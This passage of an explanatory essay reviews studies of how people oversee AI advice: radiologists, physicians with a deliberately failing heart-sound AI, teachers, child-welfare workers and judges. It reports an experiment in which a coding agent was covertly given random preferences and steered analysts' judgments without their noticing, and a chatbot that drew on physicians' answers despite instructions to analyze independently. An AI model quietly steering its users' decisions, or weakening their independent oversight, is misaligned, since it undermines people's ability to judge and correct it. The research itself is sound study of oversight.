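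The table shows how often the radiologists were correct when the AI was right and when it was wrong. It covers only findings that radiologists rarely disagree about, because the correct answer is most certain for those.

| | AI-first | AI-second |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Answering first therefore reduced agreement with right advice as well as wrong advice. Gaining 4 points on wrong advice and losing 2 on right advice improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than two thirds of the time, and this AI was right on 94 percent of all findings. At that accuracy, radiologists who answered first would catch two or three more of the AI's mistakes per 1,000 decisions and wrongly reject about 19 more of its correct answers. These figures are rough because both gaps are small compared with their margins of error.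 Over all the findings, accuracy was 91 percent in AI-first review and 90 percent in AI-second review, both lower than the accuracy of the AI alone.

One analysis is relevant to Collins's objection that following accurate advice is not a bias. The screen showed the AI's confidence in each finding as a percentage, with a red triangle if the confidence was 60 percent or more. A finding at 61 percent is hardly more likely to be real than one at 59 percent, so the triangle adds almost no information to the number beside it. A large jump in agreement with the AI at 60 percent would mean that the triangle itself influenced reviewers.

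In AI-first review, radiologists reported 48 percent of the findings just above the flagging threshold and 20 percent of those just below it. In AI-second review, they reported 40 and 25 percent. After adjusting for the gradual effect of rising AI confidence, Fogliato and colleagues estimated that crossing the threshold raised reporting by 24 percentage points in AI-first review and 11 in AI-second review. The AI-second radiologists had almost always settled on an answer before they saw the flag, so their increase probably came mostly from the X-rays. The additional 13 points in AI-first review are hard to justify as a response to information. They may reflect anchoring or just the attention that a red symbol attracts, but either way the radiologists gave the flag too much weight.

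The flag had less influence on radiologists when findings were critical. For findings that did not require urgent care, they agreed with 76 percent of the flags in AI-first review and 65 percent in AI-second review. For critical findings, the figures were 67 and 65 percent. This fits the resource-rational theory, in which people adjust further from an anchor when errors have more serious consequences, although the researchers thought of the comparison only after seeing their results.

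The radiologists who saw the AI's advice only after giving their own answer hardly used it. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the advice, and when it disagreed with them they deferred to it only about 5 percent of the time. They also rated it as less useful than did the radiologists who saw it before answering. A company that introduced this kind of review would get results close to those of staff working without the AI, even on cases where the software was better than they were.

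Answering first did not slow the radiologists down either. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but some radiologists took one minute and others more than six, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Perhaps the AI-first group spent more time weighing the advice. When radiologists in that group reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 11 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the AI-second group.

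### When the AI sees the physician's answer

The AI in that experiment gave a percentage and a flag. A chatbot can also explain and discuss its diagnosis, which might make a physician more willing to reconsider a first answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American physicians diagnosed up to six written cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to work as a partner. The chatbot gave its own analysis, compared it with the physician's, and criticized both.

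Some physicians saw the AI's analysis before writing their own. The others first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. Graders who did not know where an answer came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
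| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| AI-second | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

These physicians were much more willing to revise than the radiologists. After they saw the AI's analysis, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 percent of AI-second cases and fell in 8 percent. The overall 3-point difference between the two review orders could easily be due to chance, since Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, AI-first physicians scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference.

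So the feared anchoring did no visible harm, and early advice may even have helped. But the AI scored higher than the unaided physicians, so moving toward it usually improved an answer. The researchers planted no errors, and the trial can't show how either group would have handled a confident wrong diagnosis. One participant did catch a small mistake. The AI had said that a patient had a fever, and the physician pointed out that the case gave no such finding. (The patient's temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4.)

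The trial also revealed a problem with asking physicians to answer first. Physicians in the AI-second group pasted their own answers into the chatbot together with the case. Its instructions were to analyze the case independently, but it seems to have drawn on their answers. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the list of diagnoses that the AI was supposed to produce independently contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of AI-second cases and 3 percent of AI-first cases.

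Everett and colleagues describe this as the AI anchoring on the clinician. They made the comparison after the trial, and the sample is small. Even so, a physician who has missed the correct diagnosis may get her own list back from the AI and take it as confirmation. A company that asks reviewers to answer first should therefore hide their answers from the AI until it has produced its own.

AI-second cases took an average of 688 seconds and AI-first cases 631, but the difference was not significant. Excluding six AI-second physicians who had not followed the procedure increased the difference to 92 seconds, which was significant. Answering first may therefore have added about a minute and a half per case for these physicians, with no gain in their scores.

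### Physicians and an AI that stopped working

In both of these trials, the AI outperformed the people reviewing it. Oversight matters most when this is no longer true, for example when a software fault makes a reliable system miss heart murmurs. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice a simulated failure of this kind.

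Researchers recruited 48 people in Germany, of whom 18 were medical students in their final year, 19 were resident physicians and 11 were more experienced. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI's verdict to help. The instructions said that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in testing. In fact, the researchers had edited its verdicts so that nine of the first ten were correct, then six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

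Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict just before they heard each recording. The other half listened first, gave an answer and rated their confidence. They then saw the verdict, could replay the recording as often as they liked, and gave a final answer. Buçinca and colleagues had also asked people to answer first, in a study with pictures of meals, and Schlicker and colleagues predicted that doing so would help physicians reject the AI's mistakes.

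Average accuracy fell from 81 percent on the first ten recordings to 58 percent on the last ten because the physicians were changing correct answers to match the AI. In the group that answered before seeing the AI's advice, accuracy on those initial answers stayed about the same throughout, so the recordings had not become harder and the physicians had not become worse at interpreting them.

In the last block, every AI verdict was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were correct exactly when they disagreed with the AI. Those who saw the advice first were right 65 percent of the time. Those who answered first were right 52 percent of the time, which means they accepted 48 percent of the wrong verdicts. A participant who realized that the AI was now always wrong could have scored 100 percent by always choosing the opposite answer.

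The prediction therefore failed, but these results don't establish that answering first makes physicians worse. Over all 40 recordings, the two groups were about equally accurate. The difference of 12.5 points in the last block amounts to little more than one recording per person and, at about 1.7 times its standard error, would not be significant by itself. However, the gap between the groups changed significantly from block to block. The safer conclusion is that answering first gave no protection in the situation where it should have helped most.

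This looks like automation bias, because anchoring would have made the participants who answered before seeing the AI's output stick to their first answers, as it may have done with the veterinary radiologists.

### Why the physicians doubted themselves

Following the AI was reasonable at first. If the AI is 96 percent accurate, the odds that it is right are 24 to 1. A physician who is right 75 percent of the time has odds of only 3 to 1, so she should defer to the AI when they disagree. The difficulty is recognizing when deferring is no longer reasonable.

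The table shows what such a physician would have experienced in AI-second review. The 75 percent is an assumption, and the calculation also assumes that her errors are unrelated to the AI's.

| AI accuracy in the block | How often the AI disagrees with her first answer | How often she is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 60% | 45% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 0% | 75% | 100% |

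From the second block on, the participant should trust herself. But she can see only the middle column, where disagreements become more common, which could mean that the AI is getting worse or that she is. Participants couldn't check which, because they never learned the correct answers during the procedure. They also had a figure of 96 percent for the AI but none for themselves.

The ratings suggest that many physicians wrongly questioned their own judgment instead of the AI's, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96 percent figure led them to do so. Participants who answered first became less confident in the answers they gave before seeing the advice, although those answers remained just as accurate. Their confidence had fallen significantly by the third block, while their trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth.

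The researchers call this reading tentative, and the ratings leave room for doubt. Between the first and last blocks, confidence after seeing the advice fell from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, and trust fell almost the same amount, from 3.40 to 3.03. The claim that confidence fell faster depends on when each decline became statistically significant. Participants rated their confidence on every recording but their trust only on every fifth, so a decline in trust may have taken longer to detect.

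After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants volunteered that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a decline, ten from the AI-first group and eight from the AI-second group. Participants in the AI-second group, who answered before seeing the AI's answer, were no more likely to report a decline, even though the AI had repeatedly contradicted them.

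Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. People with the AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people without it. In the first block, participants failed the first standard because they were right 81 percent of the time and the AI was right 90 percent of the time. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than they would have done unaided, so they met the first standard and failed the second. A hospital that wants a safety net for malfunctions should care most about the second standard.

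The experiment has several limits. More than a third of the participants were still students, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants judged the recordings without meeting the patient or seeing other clinical information. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction. They therefore can't tell whether that mismatch or the AI's errors had more effect on the final results.

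Real failures are also rarely this complete. A reviewer would have much weaker evidence of trouble if an AI's accuracy fell from 96 to 85 percent than if it fell to zero. But a hospital's system would probably fail over months instead of within a single session, and its physicians would learn what happened to some of their patients.

These physicians deferred to the AI far more readily than the veterinary radiologists did, perhaps partly because they had less experience. Almost half of Schlicker's participants reported no professional experience, and participants rated their skill at judging heart sounds as 3 out of 5 on average. The radiologists did comparable work every day. Giving a first answer probably protects reviewers only if they are confident enough to stick to it, and people who need the AI's help tend to lack that confidence.

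### Analysts and an agent with random preferences

Judgments about heart sounds can be right or wrong, but much professional work involves choosing between several defensible options. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an expert can leave the coding and calculation to an AI agent and still make the important decisions herself. The paper it summarizes, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this assumption in a randomized trial with 50 data analysts who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

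The analysts had to estimate how much an advisory program had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend whether to expand the program or end it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the choices they had to make along the way:

- They could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per dollar of operating cost.
- They could compare changes over time between farms that joined and farms that didn't, or compare their levels and adjust statistically for other differences.
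- The estimate could cover only the farms that had enrolled or the whole membership.
- Each farm could count equally, or large producers could count for more.

For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favor. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

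On the four analytical choices, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. A coin flip determined which option the agent favored, so without any influence they would have agreed with it about half the time. An analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if her agent favored it. This is strong evidence of influence, because the analysts' own preferences can't explain why they agreed so often with a randomly assigned option.

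Some analysts had in effect answered first, taking a side before the agent gave its view, though nobody had required them to. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report on the trial, 60 percent of them switched if the agent took the opposite side. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate that the agent's opposition raised the probability of a switch by 53 percentage points. The veterinary radiologists switched in about 5 percent of disagreements.

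The kind of advice may explain much of the contrast. The radiologists saw a number and a red triangle, whereas the analysts received arguments from an agent that was also writing their code. People also give up a view more easily when the alternative is equally defensible. But on 77 percent of the choices, the agent stated its preference first, so the analyst had no earlier view to give up. On 39 percent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

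The coin flip had less effect on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend the option that the agent favored, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The earlier choices may already have determined the recommendation. The cooperative's board wanted the program only if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent, and according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report, each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points.

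In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to expand or end the program using only the agent's randomly assigned preferences. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. A company that examined only the last step would have concluded that the agent had little influence, although the agent had probably shaped the answer earlier.

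When the analysts explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Slightly more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The analysts may have been sincerely persuaded by good arguments, so their explanations weren't necessarily dishonest. But a manager reading such an explanation can't tell whether the analyst would have reached the same view alone.

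The analysts may also have done nothing wrong. Neither option was wrong, so this was not over-reliance, and an analyst with no strong preference loses nothing by taking the agent's suggestion. The harm arises when many people do so. KIberblick reports that when the agent was not assigned a preference, it picked the same five options in 91 percent of test runs. If a hundred teams use it, they may all reach the same conclusion and appear to confirm one another.

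IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report, says that research experience, self-rated skill, education and trust in AI did not reliably weaken the agent's influence. With only 50 analysts, the trial could have missed a moderate difference.

Expertise seems to help more when work can be plainly invalid, because an expert who checks it can recognize the problem. Checking won't reveal an error in a choice between two sound methods. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Qianou Ma and colleagues (2026) describe 20 professionals who used an AI agent to complete a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more got further through the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, which meant they finished less.

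The Anthropic trial has limits that its researchers acknowledge. They used a single task with invented data, and they had told the agent to take sides, which it might do less forcefully in ordinary use. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, and almost a third had no more than two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started. Late registration leaves room to choose a convenient analysis, which could hardly produce a 72-point effect but is a more serious concern for the borderline results.

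The analyses might have been worse without the agent. IT之家 reports serious errors in 55 percent of the analyses by people who worked without AI and 6 percent of those by people who used it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. However, 新智元 says the group without AI was 11 people who had chosen not to use the agent. The 55 percent therefore represents about six analyses, and the people who chose not to use the agent may have differed from the others in skill.

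The trial did not vary time, but it suggests that extra time by itself would not have made the analysts more independent. They worked for about an hour, far longer than any forced delay in the experiments on reviewers, and a pause doesn't supply the argument for the option that the agent left out. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should give the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before stating their own. Giving the best case for each option looks more promising, because asking for the user's view first is a form of AI-second review, and many analysts abandoned a view they already held.

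### Telling reviewers how accurate the AI is

The physicians with the failing AI also needed information more than time. They could replay every recording as often as they liked, but they could not learn from this that the AI was now wrong at least half the time.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that AI systems should give people cues that make errors easier to detect, such as an indicator of the AI's uncertainty. They did not test one, but in the second Rastogi experiment a low-confidence label was associated with a larger gain than extra time was.

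A cue of this kind helps only if it is true. The 96 percent figure in Schlicker's instructions was also a cue about how far to trust the AI, and it probably made physicians slower to suspect the AI. The figure came from an earlier test and stayed the same as the AI got worse. A hospital that displays such a figure would have to keep it up to date by comparing the AI's recent advice with confirmed diagnoses.

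An individual physician can't easily detect when an AI system is malfunctioning, because she sees a small share of the cases and may never learn the outcomes of many of them. Schlicker and colleagues therefore propose that hospitals and developers share this responsibility, since they can monitor the AI's output across many patients. If the AI suddenly classified a larger share of hearts as abnormal, for example, a hospital could see the change in its records long before one physician could distinguish it from a run of unusual patients.

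## Pooled studies and evidence that reviewers override AI too often

While the heart-sound AI was still working well, the physicians reviewing it would have done better to accept all of its verdicts. Collins thinks this is typical, and that people usually give AI advice too little weight. If he is right, making reviewers pause addresses the less common mistake of relying on AI too much.

### People with AI compared with the better of the two

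The broadest support for this view comes from meta-analysis, which averages the results of many experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Many experiments had several conditions, so there were 370 comparisons.

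Because the experiments used different scales, the researchers converted each difference to Hedges' *g*. This is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The table shows how this second comparison varied.

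| Experiments included | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 (could be due to chance) |

In one set of experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with an AI, which was right 73 percent of the time by itself. People classifying pictures of birds in the same experiments were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with an AI that was also right 73 percent of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

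*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the pooled studies from 2022 and 2023 show no average loss or gain. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the human-AI combination, because researchers measure it against whichever partner did better in the experiment, and that depends partly on luck.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for experiments with generative AI, read the papers and extract the results. By October 26, 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, since most researchers had not tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight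 outliers.

### What the average can say about delay

Neither analysis can show whether slowing reviewers down helps. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues recorded 11 features of each experiment, such as the type of task and whether the AI gave explanations, but not review time. Few of the experiments they pooled varied it.

The averages do give some information about overrides, because in most of the 2024 experiments a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. On a task with right and wrong answers, that person can do worse than the AI only by changing more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right. In the hotel task, the right answers people changed to wrong must have outnumbered the wrong answers they corrected by four per hundred.

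So over-reliance alone can't explain the loss when the AI is stronger than the reviewer. When the reviewer is stronger, over-reliance can explain it, because she may give up her own correct answers to follow the AI. Even when the AI is stronger, a reviewer could make up for her bad overrides by catching more of the AI's mistakes.

The next table gives invented counts for two reviewers whose software is right about 85 of 100 invoices. Both do worse than the software.

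| | Reviewer C | Reviewer D |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected | 5 of 85 | 17 of 85 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 15 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Correct final decisions | 80 | 80 |

These reviewers would look identical in a meta-analysis of accuracy. Reviewer C misses every mistake, so extra time with the paperwork might help her. Reviewer D already catches most of the mistakes but rejects a fifth of the good advice, so extra time would help her little and could make her even more skeptical.

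Reviewer C also shows that both sides of this debate can be right about the same person. She accepts all of the wrong advice and rejects only 6 percent of the right advice, so a researcher who measures rates would say she relies on the AI far too much. But the company would gain five correct decisions if she stopped overriding the AI.

The pooled experiments also gave participants less chance to learn than many real jobs do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that a typical experiment had one session, 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. Without this feedback, people can't easily learn when to overrule the AI.

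Where participants had this feedback, people working with AI did slightly better than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = 0.12), and without it they did slightly worse (−0.17). Neither figure clearly differs from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). Only 24 comparisons had both feedback and explanations, and no experiment assigned feedback at random, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Still, before trying a timer, a company could try telling its reviewers how past cases turned out.

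The 2024 analysis also found that, across the pooled experiments, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference, and neither did explanations on their own. The low-confidence label in the second Rastogi experiment may therefore have worked better than such labels usually do.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

A more direct test of under-reliance measures how much weight people give the advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) did this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, with 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. For each reading, the radiologists had an AI's probability that an abnormality was present, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. To judge accuracy, the researchers compared each answer with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

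The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18 percent closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. They were more accurate when they had the clinical history, which the AI never saw.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula much like Rastogi and colleagues' formula, in which an exponent sets how strongly each source of evidence counts. The exponent was 0.26 for the AI's prediction and 0.88 for the radiologist's own reading. If the AI's evidence favors an abnormality by 10 to 1, it counts as only 1.8 to 1 (10 raised to the power of 0.26). A radiologist's own reading of 2 to 1 against an abnormality is enough to cancel that out. The researchers call this underweighting of the AI's prediction automation neglect, the reverse of automation bias.

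Some discount is reasonable, because the AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray and their evidence overlaps. But the radiologists seem not to have allowed for this overlap at all. In the best-fitting formula, they count the AI's prediction as separate evidence and then give it too little weight. In a version that corrects for the overlap, the AI's exponent was still only 0.53, although this version fitted the data less well.

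Giving the AI too little weight wastes part of its benefit, but of the two errors, only ignoring the overlap can by itself make a radiologist worse than she would have been without the AI. If a finding is uncommon, an AI estimate of 30 percent may seem like a reason to suspect it, even though the estimate comes from an image the radiologist has already examined. When the AI's estimate was between 20 and 60 percent, radiologists tended to raise their own estimates, though combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. Advice therefore helped when the AI's prediction was confidently negative and hurt when it was uncertain.

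Rushing is unlikely to explain the result, because the radiologists had no time limit and spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. Spending longer on the X-ray would not have helped the radiologists learn how much of the AI's evidence they had already seen.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better. In the invoice example, the software would settle the high-confidence cases, and experts would judge many of the low-confidence ones without seeing its prediction. This is another way to focus review time where the AI is least reliable, but nobody would catch the software's mistakes in high-confidence cases.

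### Forecasters who could change the algorithm's answer

People may give an algorithm even less weight once they know that it makes mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, looked for ways to reduce this reluctance. In three studies, participants earned money for accurate forecasts and chose between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts. The researchers report that participants also performed better as a result.

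Collins reanalyzed the data from the first study and found that the benefit came from choosing the algorithm, not from changing its answers. The study is therefore weaker support for giving people the power to override than it seems. Among participants who had chosen the algorithm, the final forecasts of those who could move its predictions by up to 10 points were about as accurate as the algorithm's own, while those who could change 10 of its forecasts were less accurate than the algorithm.

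Collins reports only averages and doesn't test whether the differences could be due to chance, but the pattern suggests a compromise for numerical work. An insurer could let claims assessors adjust the AI's estimate freely within a narrow range and ask for a second opinion on larger changes. Assessors would keep enough control to be willing to use the system, and a bad override would cost less.

Experience may make people more inclined to overrule an algorithm. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that laypeople gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than the laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

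Reviewers who do worse than the AI alone have not always rejected its recommendations. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with a chatbot scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, while the chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have rejected good advice, but others may have asked the chatbot narrow questions and never seen its full diagnosis. In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, the chatbot presented its whole analysis, and physicians gained more from it.

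### More time to reject good advice

A reviewer who already gives the AI too little weight may use extra time to find more support for her own view. If she reads an invoice for another 15 seconds and finds one more oddity, that may be enough to outweigh a recommendation she should have accepted. This does more harm when the system is accurate, since under the break-even rule even a small rise in wrongful rejections cancels out the benefit of the mistakes she catches. Rice and Keller's unhurried participants rejected advice they should have accepted. Asking reviewers for their own answer first carries the same risk, since they may then hardly use the AI, as happened with the veterinary radiologists.

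The evidence that delay itself causes wrongful rejections is weaker than this argument suggests. None of the studies of under-reliance described here compared shorter and longer reviews. The first Rastogi experiment did, and longer time limits did not make people reject more advice on ordinary cases. But the model in that experiment was often wrong, so the result may not hold for a system that is right 95 percent of the time.

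Before imposing a delay, a company could take a sample of past overrides, establish the correct answers, and count how many the reviewers got right. If most of the overrides were mistakes, the company should first tell reviewers how accurate the software is and what happened when they overruled it. If most were right but reviewers missed many of the software's other errors, a delay is more likely to help.

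### Rare errors and someone to answer for them

The main reply to the argument that reviewers rely too little on AI is that oversight has purposes other than average accuracy. Discussing their own results, Vaccaro and colleagues note that a rare error in radiology or bail decisions can be extremely harmful, so it may be worth keeping a person involved even when the AI is more accurate on average.

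Oversight also gives the people affected someone to answer for the decision. If a supplier's payment is blocked by mistake, a person can explain what happened and accept the blame, which software can't do. An organization that needs such a person can't fully automate the decision, so the relevant comparison is between a person using AI and a person working alone. The pooled results favor the person using AI. A reviewer can hardly take responsibility for a case after looking at it for three seconds, which is an argument for a minimum review time even if accuracy stays the same.

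This reply works only if reviewers catch the errors that matter, and they may not. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review one piece of student work with a grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was always wrong, because some teachers saw work with four of five answers correct, which deserved an 8, and the others saw work with only one correct, which deserved a 2. A checklist marked each answer as correct or incorrect. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the grade came from either a colleague or an algorithm.

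| | Average distance from the fair grade, colleague's label | Average distance from the fair grade, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Grade too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Grade too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Goulas and colleagues found that teachers corrected less of the error in harsh grades when the grades were labeled as coming from an algorithm. The remaining error was 0.30 points, or 22 percent, larger after adjusting for differences among the teachers. The label made no significant difference to lenient grades. In this case, experts overrode the AI too little, which hurt students who deserved better marks.

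It is unclear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the algorithm as more competent when it was harsh, but they also report that teachers rated human graders' ability higher in both situations. Because every grade was wrong, the experiment could detect over-reliance but not under-reliance. Its results don't contradict the radiologists' results, since people can give an AI too little weight in general and still fail to correct a serious mistake.

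The larger problem is that teachers stayed well short of the fair grade with either label. The checklist already gave them that grade, so a longer review could have helped only those who hadn't read the checklist carefully.

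## What records of real review work show

Researchers who plant errors, as in the experiment with the Greek teachers, know which advice is wrong, but records of real work seldom contain that information. The records do show what reviewers do when a child's safety or a patient's bill depends on the decision, and they can cover months or years instead of a single session.

### Child-welfare calls with a faulty risk score

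A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to probe trials in real work. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculates from government records on the family. If the score for the risk that a child will have to leave home is 18 or more, the screen labels the investigation mandatory, though a worker can still decline it with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, which made some of the displayed scores wrong.

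De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 calls. Their data run from January 2015, before the tool existed, to December 2017. They left out calls that the county had to investigate by law, such as reports of sexual abuse. In the table, a high-risk call is one that should have had the mandatory label, whether or not the label appeared.

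| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| High-risk calls before the tool | 58% |
| High-risk calls after the tool arrived | 71% |
| All calls with the mandatory label on the screen | 66% |
| Calls with the label on the screen by mistake | 57% |

Workers declined 34 percent of the investigations labeled mandatory, and 43 percent of those labeled mandatory by mistake, even though declining required a supervisor's approval. In Beck's experiment, that kind of extra work made people miss more errors.

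Workers also compensated for scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. More than half of the investigations into calls scored too low led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the other investigations, which supports the workers' choices.

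The workers may not have noticed any errors. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, which still held the correct information. A worker who formed her own view from these sources would have departed from wrong scores more often than from right ones, even without suspecting a software error.

Scores that were too high caused more trouble, and workers showed no clear tendency to correct them except at the top of the scale. Workers still investigated 57 percent of the calls with a mistaken label, compared with about 45 percent of all calls. Some of that difference is reasonable. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so many of these calls probably did involve fairly high risk.

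After the tool arrived, workers investigated high-risk calls about equally often whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The mandatory label can't account for the whole rise from 58 to 71 percent, because the rate was just as high for calls without the label. This is hard to explain, but the tool may have led workers to consult the family's records more often in general, or the calls with faulty scores may have differed in some other way.

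The "right" score in this study is the one the model would have produced from correct inputs, and even that score could be wrong about a family. The data also don't include how long workers spent on each call, so they can't show whether workers who took longer resisted more errors.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers did well partly because they could inspect the underlying records and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The physicians whose heart-sound AI was failing could also inspect the evidence as often as they liked, yet they abandoned many correct answers. Experience working without the tool may therefore have mattered more than access to the records. If so, people who join the hotline now might not do as well.

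### Judges with risk scores

Many American courts give judges a similar score to help them decide whether to release a defendant before trial. De-Arteaga and colleagues review research which found that the scores reduced jailing less than people had hoped, or not at all. A major reason was that judges differed widely in how far they followed the scores. If the scores had strongly influenced every judge, the judges' decisions should have changed more.

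Some of the departures from the tools' recommendations did harm. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, found that the racial gap in jailing grew after risk scores were introduced. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the scores more closely. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. At the Allegheny hotline, by contrast, workers' willingness to follow the tool did not differ by race in a way that would widen existing gaps.

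Court records can't easily show which individual overrides were mistakes. If a judge jails a defendant with a low risk score, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have returned for trial.

Sentencing in Maryland partly gets around this problem, because court staff sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. No AI was involved, but the mistakes work like probe trials. In a study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, judges tended to follow recommendations that were too lenient for violent offenses and to discount recommendations that were too harsh.

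The hotline workers did roughly the reverse. They compensated for scores that were too low but mostly missed those that were too high. If a recommendation acted only as an anchor, errors in either direction should sway reviewers about equally. Reviewers may instead be more alert to the mistake they would regret more. A hotline worker who misses a child in danger has far more to answer for than one who orders an unnecessary visit.

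### Insurance denials in about a second

Hotline workers and judges had time to consider a case, but doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, were denying claims almost instantly, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023. Cigna's PxDx software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on the company's list of acceptable diagnoses for the procedure. If it isn't, the software sends the claim to a company doctor, who signs the denial. PxDx follows a fixed list and does not learn from data, but the doctor is in the same position as a person reviewing an AI.

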